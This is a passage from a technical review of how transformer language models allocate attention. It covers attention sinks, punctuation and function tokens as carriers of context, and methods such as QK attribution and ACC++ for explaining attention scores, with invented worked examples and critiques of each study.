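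Luger and colleagues think both cases belong to a broader behaviour, but they could not state a rule that describes that behaviour or covers the head's many other examples. It is also unclear why the earlier head wrote the Zambian features at "a" rather than at another word. The replacements changed only the attending country, so they don't directly test whether the features stored at "a" cause the attention.

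### Earlier evidence from labels and commas

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) described similar processes in *Label Words are Anchors*. They gave GPT2-XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J a few labelled examples, such as a film review followed by "Positive", and then a new text to classify. Stopping the label words from attending to any earlier text in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably. Doing the same in the last five layers, or to other words chosen at random, had little effect.

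In later layers, the final token's attention to each label word predicted which label the model would output, with an AUC of nearly 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models therefore seem to collect information from each example at its label and use it later. Label words such as "Positive" do carry meaning, but the results were similar with labels unrelated to the task.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the examples with stored vectors from the label positions. This made GPT2-XL and GPT-J 1.8 times as fast with little loss of accuracy, which supports the researchers' account. GPT2-XL's average accuracy rose by 16.7% when they trained an adjustment to how much attention each label gets, but this is weaker evidence because the training used additional examples.

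In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 short film reviews that ended with "This movie is". Some heads attended directly from the end of the prompt to the words that expressed an opinion. Two other heads wrote the sentiment to the position of the last "movie", a neutral word, and later heads read it from there.

They then located a direction in the residual stream that represents sentiment and erased it while a model classified real reviews. Erasing it everywhere removed 76% of the model's accuracy above chance, and erasing it only at commas removed 36%. This is good evidence that the model uses sentiment stored at commas, because the intervention removes only the sentiment information from each comma's vector.

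### Do models need the punctuation?

In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then zeroed the residual stream at chosen positions after one layer at a time. They called punctuation necessary if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed it, and sufficient if accuracy stayed high when they kept only the full stops and the question mark.

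In GPT-2, punctuation was necessary and sufficient in five of 12 layers. In a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, this was true of only one of 24 layers, and in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters it was true of none. Even the GPT-2 result probably overstates the role of punctuation. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was sufficient, but it is also the last token of the prompt, where the model probably computes its answer, so any token in that position might look essential.

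These tests are hard to interpret. At layer 4, GPT-2 did well when only the question mark was left, but badly when only the full stops were missing, even though the question mark was still intact. Its accuracy fell as the researchers restored more of the other words. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that these words dilute the information at the question mark. If so, a token can be sufficient by itself even if the model doesn't normally rely on it.

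Swapping vectors between texts gave clearer results. Chauhan and colleagues took a text that began "Dave is nice", replaced the vector at its first full stop with the vector at the full stop after "Ben is purple" in another text, and asked whether Ben was purple. At layer 4, DeepSeek gave the answer that fitted the other text about 60% of the time, compared with just over 20% at other layers. Swapping the whole first sentence lost much of its effect at the same layer, as expected if the information had moved to the full stop. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, but Gemma hardly responded to the swap at the full stop. The models differ in size, training and design, so the experiment does not show why their results differed.

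In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text they could recover from a single token. They combined the token's vectors from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the text from the combination. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, reconstruction worked best from determiners and punctuation and worst from nouns. But a trained decoder can recover information that the original model never uses, so the test shows what information a token's vectors hold, not whether later heads read it.

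They then removed such tokens from the questions in MMLU and in BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of other text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Removed from the text | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, BABILong | Mistral-7B, MMLU | Mistral-7B, BABILong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0 | 38.8 | 42.3 | 37.3 |
| Articles | 41.5 | 38.9 | 41.3 | 36.8 |
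| Punctuation | 41.9 | 35.9 | 41.1 | 32.2 |
| Common function words | 36.5 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 32.4 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged harmless | 40.3 | 36.0 | 39.2 | 31.2 |

Razzhigaev and colleagues concluded that models often store important context at these tokens. But deleting words also makes the text less familiar and can change its meaning, so accuracy might fall even if the model stored nothing there. On BABILong, Mistral did no better when GPT-4o deleted words cautiously than when all common function words were removed, which suggests that some of the differences in accuracy are noise or that GPT-4o deleted words that mattered.

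### The function-token hypothesis

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, proposed a general role for these tokens. They define function tokens by frequency, as the 122 most common tokens, which make up 40% of a large training corpus. Most are punctuation marks and words such as "the" and "of". The hypothesis has two parts:

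- When a model processes a text, function tokens activate the features from the context that best predict the next token.
- During training, a model learns new features mainly by predicting the content words that follow function tokens.

The idea is plausible because the word after "of the" often depends on what the whole passage is about. In the middle of a phrase, the current word already narrows what the next word could be.

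Zhang and colleagues tested the first part with a sparse autoencoder of about a million features on Gemma 2 9B, recording which tokens activated each feature in 10,000 documents. In a middle layer, the full stop alone activated 51% of the features at least once, and the ten most common tokens together activated 76%.

Frequency could explain much of this, since a token that occurs in more contexts has more chances to activate each feature. A fairer comparison would use the same number of occurrences for every token. However, frequency doesn't explain why the full stop's share rose from 23% in layer 9 to 51% in layer 20, because both layers were given the same texts. The rise could reflect a gradual build-up of context, or the autoencoder for layer 20 may assign more features to each token.

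In another test, the model was asked to name the capital of Russia in Chinese. A feature for speaking Chinese became active at "Chinese" and again at tokens such as the colon and the last line break. Adding this feature at the last line break of a prompt asking where Mount Fuji is made the model answer in Chinese. Adding a feature for Russia there made it answer "Russia". But that line break is the last token before the answer, so the intervention might have worked with any token in its place.

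To test the second part of the hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues trained two models and compared their loss on four kinds of prediction. A higher loss means a worse prediction.

| Current token | Next token | Loss, 1.5 billion parameters | Loss, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Content | 4.88 | 4.27 |
| Content | Content | 3.69 | 3.08 |
| Function | Function | 2.12 | 1.87 |
| Content | Function | 1.90 | 1.64 |

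They concluded that predicting content words after function tokens dominates training and drives the growth of features. A high loss doesn't establish this, because many different words can follow "the", so some uncertainty will remain however much a model learns. The larger model also improved by the same amount, 0.61, on content words after either kind of token.

### Replacing function words and inserting commas

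Dangal and Shakya built on this hypothesis by suggesting that function words might form a chain of relays, each preserving context over a short distance. To test this, they chose a content word as the target and replaced all the prepositions, articles or punctuation marks in the text just before it with line breaks. As a control, they replaced the same number of random content words.

The next table gives the average fall in the target's probability. The percentages show how often, across about 20 window lengths, replacing function words lowered that probability more than the control did.

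| Replaced tokens | GPT-2 | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 0.028 (35%) | 0.088 (76%) | 0.012 (0%) |
| Articles | 0.022 (35%) | 0.054 (10%) | 0.020 (38%) |
| Punctuation | 0.009 (0%) | 0.026 (0%) | 0.009 (5%) |

Only prepositions in OPT-1.3B stand out. As the window grew from five tokens to 50, the damage rose from 0.064 to 0.094, while the control fell from 0.126 to 0.063. Dangal and Shakya saw the growing gap as evidence that prepositions help carry context over longer distances.

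The test's design alone could produce this gap. The test always replaces the prepositions closest to the target, but if it picks random content words from the same window, a longer window leaves more of the closest content words in place. Most of the damage from missing prepositions also appeared with just five tokens, which involve no long chain.

The line break is also a poor substitute, because it can be an attention sink or hold information itself. Repeating the experiment with the same settings changed the estimated damage by up to a factor of two, more than most of the differences between prepositions and the control.

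In a second experiment, they inserted commas between neighbouring content words to roughly mark clause boundaries. As a control, they inserted random content words at random positions. They report that, at a distance of 80 tokens, commas lowered GPT-2's probability for the target by 0.007 and random words lowered it by 0.029. These figures suggest that commas did less harm than random words but did not improve the prediction. However, the signs are inconsistent, since a negative change counts as damage for GPT-2 and as a benefit for LLaMA-3.2-1B.

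LLaMA-3.2-3B gave more positive results. At a distance of 50 tokens, commas moved the target up by an average of 3,294 places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, compared with 280 for the control. But the target's probability barely changed, so many targets probably remained far too low in the ranking for the model to choose. The experiments used only four or five random seeds. Commas at the approximate boundaries worked better than tokens inserted at regular intervals, which suggests that position matters, but the control used both different words and different positions, so it can't separate their effects.

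Inserting commas seemed to help, but biasing attention towards existing function words did not. Dangal and Shakya's explanation is that a new comma gives the model another position at which to gather information, whereas the bias only increases attention to vectors that are already fixed. But they applied the bias in every layer, so it also changed the information available to later layers at those positions.

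They attribute the differences between models partly to position encoding. OPT adds a learned vector for each position, so it may need function words to keep track of distance, while LLaMA's rotary encoding already supplies this information. GPT-2 also uses learned position vectors, but it doesn't depend on prepositions the way OPT does.

### The end marker in a translation model

Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, studied a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. One part of the model processes the source sentence, and another attends to it while generating the translation. When the model translated English into four African languages, 78% to 87% of this attention went to special tokens, almost all of it to the marker at the end of the source sentence. Content words received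 9% to 17%.

Mutisya and Mugane argue that these sinks depend on the type of token rather than its position. The language tag at the start of the sentence received only about 2% of the attention, so being first does not make a token a sink in this model. But the end marker always comes last, and they didn't move it, so its position could still be why it is a sink.

They removed special tokens, language tags and punctuation from the attention patterns and rescaled the remaining weights. They then measured how evenly the attention was spread, using its cosine with a uniform distribution. For *n* weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on that sum to one, this is

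evenness = 1 / √(*n*(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …))

Suppose, as an invented example, that the end marker has a weight of 0.85 and four words have weights of 0.06, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. The result is 0.52. Removing the end marker and rescaling the other four weights raises it to 0.93.

Filtering changed the actual results almost as much. Evenness rose from 36.7% to 70.7% when the model received the correct translation so far, and from 28.7% to 53.8% when it had to continue its own translation. The difference between the two conditions grew from 8.0 to 16.9 percentage points, which Mutisya and Mugane describe as a finding that the sinks had hidden. As a share of the first condition's evenness, though, the difference hardly changed (22% before filtering and 24% after). They also describe attention in the second condition as more diffuse, but by their own measure it is more concentrated.

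Filtering is reasonable for studying how the model attends to content words, but it may remove information that matters for the translation. NLLB-200's encoder has no causal mask, so the end marker can gather information from every word in the source sentence. Mutisya and Mugane did not test whether it does. Rescaling also exaggerates the weights on content words, here by a factor of about 6 to 11.

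### Telling a carrier from an idle sink

Several of the interventions described so far can help show whether a heavily attended comma or end marker carries information or is an idle sink.

| Test | Idle sink | Position that carries information |
|---|---|---|
| Change the earlier text and compare the vectors at the position | Nearly the same vector | Different vector |
| Erase one relevant feature at the position | Little effect | Worse answer |
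| Use the position's vector from another text | Little effect | Answer shifts towards the other text |
| Remove all attention to the position | Often a large effect | Often a large effect |

Removing all attention doesn't tell the two apart, as Fesser and colleagues found in image models. If a vector changes with the earlier text, it contains information about that text, but the model may not use it. Swapping vectors shows both that the position matters and what it contributes. A negative result is less conclusive, because the model may hold the same information at several positions.

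Another option is to stop the position from collecting information, as Wang and colleagues did with label words. But Kiya and colleagues turned an ordinary token into a sink by forcing it to attend only to itself, so blocking all of a position's attention to earlier text may have side effects. Blocking only the link that supposedly carries the information is safer. In the Ivory Coast example, researchers could stop the earlier head from attending from "a" to the charity's name, then check whether the later head's weight of 0.87 falls.

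## Can we explain why a head attended where it did?

Researchers can often identify which properties of two tokens gave the pair a high attention score, and in several cases they have changed a model's answer by changing those properties. The resulting attention weight is harder to explain, since it also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Researchers have barely studied attention sinks with feature-based methods, although sinks receive much of the attention.

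In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote in *Progress on Attention* that the core remaining problem in understanding attention is why models attend where they do. Their group at Anthropic could already describe much of the information that heads move and the positions they move it between, but nearly all of its methods used the model's attention patterns without explaining them.

### What a frozen pattern leaves out

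Anthropic had been tracing answers with attribution graphs, in which each node is a feature active at some position and each link shows how much one feature contributed to another or to the output. Researchers replace the MLP layers with transcoders, networks that imitate these layers using a small number of features. They also freeze the attention patterns, treating the attention weights from one run of the model as fixed numbers. With both changes, a feature's influence is a sum of separate contributions.

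A graph built this way shows what information passed from one position to another, but not why a head attended where it did. For the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, it would contain the same kind of link from "A" even if the model had picked "A" at random. The choice of 1945 over 1776 and 1865 happens in the QK circuit, and the method takes that circuit's result as given. The graph also adds up the contributions of all heads, so it doesn't show which heads made the link. According to Kamath and colleagues, this missing information made attribution graphs useless for many prompts.

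### Splitting a score into pairs of features

In July 2025 Kamath and colleagues introduced QK attribution to fill this gap. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, which rewrites the vector at the attending position *i* as

*x*ᵢ = *a*₁**f**₁ + *a*₂**f**₂ + … + **b** + **e**ᵢ

Here **f**₁, **f**₂, … are the directions of the active features, and *a*₁, *a*₂, … are their strengths. The bias **b** is a constant vector that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction, and the error **e**ᵢ is the original vector minus its reconstruction. The vector at the attended position *j* has the same form, with strengths *c*₁, *c*₂, ….

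If *W* combines the query and key matrices into one, the attention score is (leaving out normalisation and position encoding)

score(*i*, *j*) = *x*ᵢᵀ*W* *x*ⱼ / √*d*

Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of parts. The term for feature *m* at the attending position and feature *n* at the attended position is

*a*ₘ*c*ₙ × (**f**ₘᵀ*W* **f**ₙ / √*d*)

The other terms pair a feature with a bias, a bias with a bias, or an error with any part of the other vector. All the terms add up exactly to the score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same expansion and stresses that the factor in brackets depends on the weights, not the text. The text determines only how active each feature is, so researchers can calculate in advance which pairs of features raise the score in a given head.

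Suppose a feature for "answer needed" has a strength of 2 at the end of the multiple-choice prompt, and a feature for "correct answer" has a strength of 4 at 1945. If the factor in brackets is 0.25, this pair adds 2 × 4 × 0.25 = 2 to the score. The table gives a full set of invented terms for the three answers.

| Part of the attending vector | Part of the attended vector | 1776 | 1945 | 1865 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
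| "Answer needed" | "Answer option" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| "Answer needed" | "Correct answer" | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Bias | "Correct answer" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All other pairs, including errors | | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Score | | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

After softmax, 78.7% of the attention shared by the three answers goes to 1945. A real attention score has many more terms than this example. With 50 active features at each of the two positions, plus a bias and an error, there are 52 × 52 = 2,704. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

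### Finding the heads behind a link

A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, so researchers also need to know which scores are worth explaining. For each link in an attribution graph, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributed, which they call the head loading. If a source feature at position *j* has strength *a*ₛ and direction **v**ₛ, and a target feature at position *i* has strength *a*ₜ and direction **v**ₜ, the loading of head *h* is

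loading(*h*) = *a*ₛ*a*ₜ × (**v**ₜᵀ*O*ₕ*V*ₕ**v**ₛ) × weightₕ(*i*, *j*)

where *V*ₕ and *O*ₕ are the head's value and output matrices. The middle factor measures how far the OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. Suppose the strengths are 2 and 3. A head with a middle factor of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4. Another head may attend even more strongly to the same token, with a weight of 0.9, but with a middle factor of 0.02 its loading is only 0.11.

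This formula works only for links that cross a single layer. Across several layers, information can pass through one head after another, so the number of possible routes multiplies with each layer. If each layer has 16 heads and information can also stay in the residual stream, there are 17 options per layer, or about 2 trillion routes through ten layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the residual stream as features after every layer and calculating links only between neighbouring layers. Each link can still include contributions from several heads in the same layer, but not from a chain of heads across layers.

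They also tried training autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and replacing attention layers with multi-token transcoders. With both, errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graphs. In the method they chose, however, contributions that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear, so a link may describe what happened on one prompt but not hold for slightly different ones.

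### Cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the prompt about Aunt Sally, the model has to predict "Sally" after the second "Aunt". The heads with high loadings attended to "Sally" because they attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by turning down the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", but only where it entered the keys of the selected heads, which were roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

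The researchers changed only the keys, so the value vectors at "Sally" still held the same information. The loss of copying is therefore good evidence that the feature guided attention. But the number of heads they had to change may overstate how many the model normally uses. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect, probably because later heads could no longer start attending to "Sally" when the selected ones stopped.

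One attention score can have several independent causes, which a heat map would show as a single weight. In an example with a longer name, the model predicts "Sue" after reading "Aunt Mary Sue" and a later "Aunt Mary". A "Mary" feature at the attending position matched a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue", and features for the names of aunts and uncles also matched each other. These two causes hardly interacted, since the "Mary" feature did not combine strongly with the feature for aunts and uncles.

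For the multiple-choice question, the heads tended by default to attend to correct answers. This tendency appeared as a term between the bias at the attending position and a "correct answer" feature, and it grew stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues turned the "correct answer" feature down at the correct answer, 1945, and in further runs also turned it up at one of the wrong answers. They regard the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation of the mechanism.

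This explains why the heads selected "B", but it doesn't fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as the right date and activated the "correct answer" feature there. The graph pointed to features for the end of the war, both at 1945 and in the question, but autoencoder errors hid how information travelled between them.

In the third case, attention itself checks whether a property fits an object. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Some heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and write a feature for plausible properties. Discordance heads attend between the same positions when the two don't fit, and write a feature for statements that don't fit. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and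 then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

QK attribution clearly separates the two groups of heads. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of concordance heads and lowered those of discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite. In the prompt with the yellow banana, Kamath and colleagues turned down a "yellow" feature and turned up a "red" one in the queries of both groups. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger intervention. This may be because a statement has to pass several checks to be judged correct, while a single mismatch is enough to reject it.

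The same heads seem to check simple sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, where a feature for numbers separated by 5 matches the "5". Both groups of heads attend to the same word, so a heat map averaged over all heads could look much the same for a true statement and a false one.

These interventions are stronger evidence than the lists of terms alone, since a plausible feature can appear in a list without affecting the answer. But they cover only a few prompts in one model, and the researchers chose which features to change after reading the descriptions.

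### Comparing matching and non-matching pairs

QK attribution depends on an autoencoder, which may divide the model's information into unsuitable features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property they want to study and need no extra training. They collect queries together with keys that match them in this property and keys that don't, while keeping everything else the same on average. They then calculate

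Δ*C* = average of *qk*ᵀ for matching pairs − average of *qk*ᵀ for non-matching pairs

The matrix *qk*ᵀ contains the product of every coordinate of the query with every coordinate of the key. Suppose the first coordinate of both vectors represents a category as 1 or −1, and the second represents something unrelated. The average product of the first coordinates is 1 for pairs with matching categories and −1 for other pairs. If the average product of the second coordinates is 0.6 in both groups, subtracting the second group's averages from the first's leaves 2 for the category and 0 for the unrelated coordinate. Singular value decomposition then writes the resulting matrix as a sum of paired directions, one in query space and one in key space. This identifies the directions that represent the category and how many there are.

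Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single heads they had trained to match two known properties. When a head had enough dimensions for both properties, the method found the right number for each. When it had too few, the head represented the two properties in shared dimensions, and the method gave wrong numbers.

In Llama 3.1-8B, the researchers studied heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list, such as all the fruits. Each of five categories needed only one direction. When they swapped the part of the keys along these directions between a fruit and an animal, for example, much of the attention moved with it. Swapping five random dimensions had far less effect. Some attention did not move, so these heads must also respond to something else.

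Another set of prompts listed nine objects in nine boxes, and the model had to name the box that held a given object. A head could find the right box by the object's list position or by its identity, and Lee and colleagues found matches of both kinds. List position usually took two or three dimensions, and identity took nine or ten. Swapping the dimensions for either one moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both sets moved most of it.

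The same directions can divide an attention score into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. In one example, order raised the score of one wrong box and identity raised the score of another. These mistakes would be hard to see in the attention weights, because softmax shrinks the smaller scores. But if the directions for order and identity overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever property the researchers subtract first.

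The remainder is useful because it shows how much of the score the chosen properties do not explain. But the method can find only properties researchers already suspect. The subtraction also cancels any effect that is equal for matching and non-matching keys, so a head's general tendency to attend to nouns, for example, would remain unexplained.

### Using a head's own directions

A head's weights can also suggest which directions matter. Singular value decomposition writes the combined query and key matrix *W* as a sum of terms, each with a direction **u**ₖ for the attending token, a direction **v**ₖ for the attended token and a size *σ*ₖ. Before division by √*d*, the score becomes

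score(*i*, *j*) = *σ*₁(*x*ᵢ · **u**₁)(**v**₁ · *x*ⱼ) + *σ*₂(*x*ᵢ · **u**₂)(**v**₂ · *x*ⱼ) + …

A head in the smallest GPT-2 model has 64 such terms. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that a few of them usually account for the whole score. For each score, they discarded the largest group of terms that added up to zero or less. Typically 20 or fewer remained, and often two or three. A head that attends to the previous token relied mainly on one term. A head that detects repeated tokens used many, as expected if it has to compare the tokens' whole identities.

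They used these directions to trace how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. For each head, they looked for earlier heads that had written something in the relevant directions. Removing these signals generally made the model worse at choosing the right name, and strengthening them made it better, although the changes hardly altered the residual stream (the cosine before and after was generally above 0.999). Of the heads in the most frequent links, 52% appeared in an earlier account of the same task, and they covered 69% of the heads listed there. Some of the differences may reflect real discoveries, because the trace included very active heads that the earlier work had not discussed.

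The rule for discarding terms keeps only positive ones, so it can show what raised a score, but not what lowered it or what happened to the scores of competing tokens.

### From a score to a weight

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. Their method calculates scores for every position, including negative terms, but does not automatically find the terms that kept a head from attending elsewhere. In the invented table, the largest term for 1945 is 4.0, for being an answer option. This term raises the answer options' scores relative to the rest of the prompt, but it doesn't explain why 1945 scored higher than 1776, because both have it.

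Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, addressed this with a method called ACC++. It builds on attention-causal communication, the idea that heads communicate by writing signals in the few directions that later heads use for their scores. A candidate signal is what one earlier component wrote in one direction. If a candidate adds *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on to the scores of the available tokens, a slight strengthening of it changes the weight *w*ₛ of token *s* at the rate

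*w*ₛ × (*c*ₛ − (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …))

The bracket compares the candidate's contribution to token *s* with its average contribution to all tokens. It is zero if the candidate contributes equally to every token. Because this rate changes as the weights change, ACC++ averages it while raising all scores gradually from zero to their actual values. This is the integrated gradients method applied to an attention weight.

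If we apply the calculation to the invented table, the weight of 1945 rises by 45.4 percentage points, from 33.3% to 78.7%. Being an answer option accounts for none of this increase. The match between "answer needed" and "correct answer" contributes 45.4 points, the bias 11.3, and the remaining terms −11.3. This explains why the head attended to 1945 more than to the other answers, whereas the original list began with a feature they share.

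ACC++ then removes the candidates with the largest effects until the weight falls below a threshold. It repeats the process for the earlier heads that wrote those candidates. The next table compares the average number of links ACC++ found in the name task with the number found by the original version, which approximated the effect of softmax with a linear formula.

| Model | Original method | ACC++ |
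|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |

By this test, most of the original links were not needed to explain the attention weights. The exact numbers depend on the threshold, and a lower threshold produces a larger graph. Franco and colleagues set the threshold by inspecting typical weights. For the name task, it was 2.5 divided by the number of available tokens, or 12.5% for a text of 20 tokens.

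The traces also showed that a head can attend to the right name for different reasons. When the answer was the second name in a sentence, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four GPT-2 heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a later head used this mark to find the name. When the answer was the first name, the same later head relied on broader signals about parallel structure. Pythia's circuits depended more on the wording than on the order of the names, so an explanation from one model may not apply to another.

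A language model wrote descriptions of these signals, and a language model then judged whether each description fitted texts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random texts. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 were interpretable, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The test is lenient because a description only has to do better than chance to pass. ACC++ also stops tracing at MLP layers, so if an MLP layer produced the signal that attracted attention, the trace doesn't show why.

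### Rules and learned matches

The methods so far mostly explain attention in a single prompt. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules that hold across texts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small and searched for pairs of input features that activate each output feature. For example, one output feature activates on "then" when "If" appeared earlier in the text.

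About 100 rules of this kind were enough to describe most features well, though later layers needed more rules and their descriptions were less accurate. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate the texts with the strongest activations from random texts with none, with no borderline cases.

Because tokens compete for attention in softmax, a feature can also depend on a token being absent. One feature responds to "com" after "://", but much less if "twitter" occurs in the text, because "twitter" draws attention away from "://" and its value vector lowers the feature's activation. Inserting distractors like "twitter" at the beginning of texts weakened features in the first layer, and more copies weakened them further. A researcher who looked only at the feature's strongest examples would see ordinary web addresses and miss the exception. It is unclear how common distractors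 are, since Friedman and colleagues variously describe the share of features that have them as over a quarter, over a third and a majority.

Other heads seem to count how often a token occurs. One feature, for example, becomes more active the more often "games" occurs. An attention sink such as the BOS token can make this possible. If the BOS token and every "games" have the same score, and all other tokens have very low scores, one occurrence of "games" receives half of the attention, two together receive two thirds, and three receive three quarters. The BOS token's meaning doesn't explain this pattern, but without the token, the total attention on "games" would be close to one whether the word occurred once or several times.

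Jermyn and colleagues proposed a method that would learn features specifically for attention, called QK diagonalisation. One encoder turns a head's queries into features and another does the same for its keys. Each query feature can interact only with the key feature of the same number:

score(*i*, *j*) ≈ *g*₁(*q*ᵢ)*h*₁(*k*ⱼ) + *g*₂(*q*ᵢ)*h*₂(*k*ⱼ) + …

With 1,000 features on each side, this leaves 1,000 possible matches to interpret instead of a million pairs. Training adjusts the encoders until the softmax of these scores resembles the head's real attention pattern, so the method takes competition between tokens into account from the start.

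The early results were mixed. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to reproduce the patterns accurately with only a few active features. Around 1,000 features accounted for almost all of induction, the copying behaviour that also completes "Aunt Sally". Some were quite specific, such as one for surnames and one for words that describe directions. Adding more features didn't improve the result, and in versions that covered several heads, the extra features cancelled one another out.

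They suspected that a match between single directions is too simple, and turned to features with several dimensions. Lee and colleagues later found that matching an object's identity takes nine or ten dimensions, which supports this suspicion, although their categories needed only one dimension each.

### Biases, positions and errors

Non-semantic attention is harder to explain with these methods, because the attended word doesn't indicate what to look for. Much of the explanation may then be in the terms that have no feature description.

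A bias on the attended side adds the same amount to every token's score (leaving out normalisation and position encoding), so it has no effect after softmax. When a bias on the attending side combines with a feature at the attended position, the head favours that feature whatever the current token is. The heads that favour correct answers have such a preference, as do heads that favour names.

Position encoding complicates QK attribution. With rotary encoding, the contribution of a pair of features depends on the distance between the tokens, and so does the term that pairs the two biases. Cheng and colleagues found that heads with slash patterns have nearly the same queries or keys for every token before rotation. In such a head, QK attribution would probably assign most of the score to the bias term. That unlabelled term would then be the right explanation, since the head attends by distance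 and not by any feature of the text.

Kamath and colleagues mostly left position out of their analysis. In the Aunt Sally prompt, they explained attention from "Sally" to "Aunt" as a match between a first name and a title. But if a text contained several titles, the head would also need positional information to choose the nearest one. ACC++ includes position by rotating the internal vectors before analysing them. The scores are then exact, but the same feature can point in different directions at different positions in the text, which may make the signals harder to describe.

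Error terms are the least informative. They may contain a feature that the autoencoder missed, or many small contributions with no common meaning. A large error term means the explanation is incomplete, even if the largest labelled terms look convincing.

### Has anyone decomposed attention to a sink?

Researchers have decomposed attention to sinks into mathematical parts, but no published study seems to have broken it down into recognisable features. Franco and Crovella excluded heads that attend to the first token. Kamath and colleagues describe only cases of attention to words or answers.

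The most complete decomposition is by Ran-Milo and colleagues, who separate the effect of the query bias in GPT-2 from that of the rest of the query.

In QK attribution terms, the query bias raises heads' attention scores for keys with a "first position" feature, whatever the query token is. The attention that remained without the query biases must come from the match between the key and the rest of the query. Nobody has yet divided that match into features.

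In Llama models, Chen, Lee and colleagues traced the separation between the sink's key and other keys to the key matrix. Before this matrix is applied, the sink's normalised vector is only at right angles to those of ordinary tokens, not pointing away from them. This describes the sink's geometry but doesn't identify what in the current token strengthens or weakens its attention to the sink.

Without this information, an explanation of attention to an ordinary word can also be wrong. Suppose a sink has a score of 6 and a relevant word has a score of 2, so the word gets about 2% of the attention the two share. If a feature of the current token lowers the sink's score to 1, the word's share rises to 73%, although every term in the word's own score stays the same. A researcher who examined only those terms would miss the cause. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which normally attends to the BOS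 token, would be a good test case. Decomposing both scores could show whether the head attends to the apostrophe because the apostrophe's score rises or because the BOS token's score falls.

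## Can a head be given a single role?

Researchers tend to name a head, such as an "induction head" or "retrieval head", after the behaviour they first noticed in it. The same head may do something unrelated on other text, and other heads may share the behaviour it is named for. Several groups have therefore tried to divide attention layers into smaller units that each have one role, with partial success. Heads that clearly matter for a task also have not always carried the requested computation from one prompt to another, so even strong evidence from one kind of prompt may not show that a head has a general role.

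### Two familiar heads on a wider range of text

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to re-examine two heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers already knew from particular tasks. One, in an early layer, helps compute line length by attending from each newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also links the parts of years and of split words. The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and the remaining three digits, and the head attends from "776" back to "1", as it does from "ability" back to "interpret".

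To check whether these behaviours were distinct within the head itself, the researchers looked for the directions in which its queries, keys and outputs varied most. All three sets of vectors formed separate clusters for years, words and newlines. Luger and colleagues use such clusters to suggest hypotheses rather than to test them, because vectors can vary a lot in a direction that has no effect on the attention score.

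The head's response to years has a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs showed in single examples. In those examples, QK attribution paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggested that the head responds to any year in the range. When the researchers tried one year after another in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The cause of this limit is unclear.

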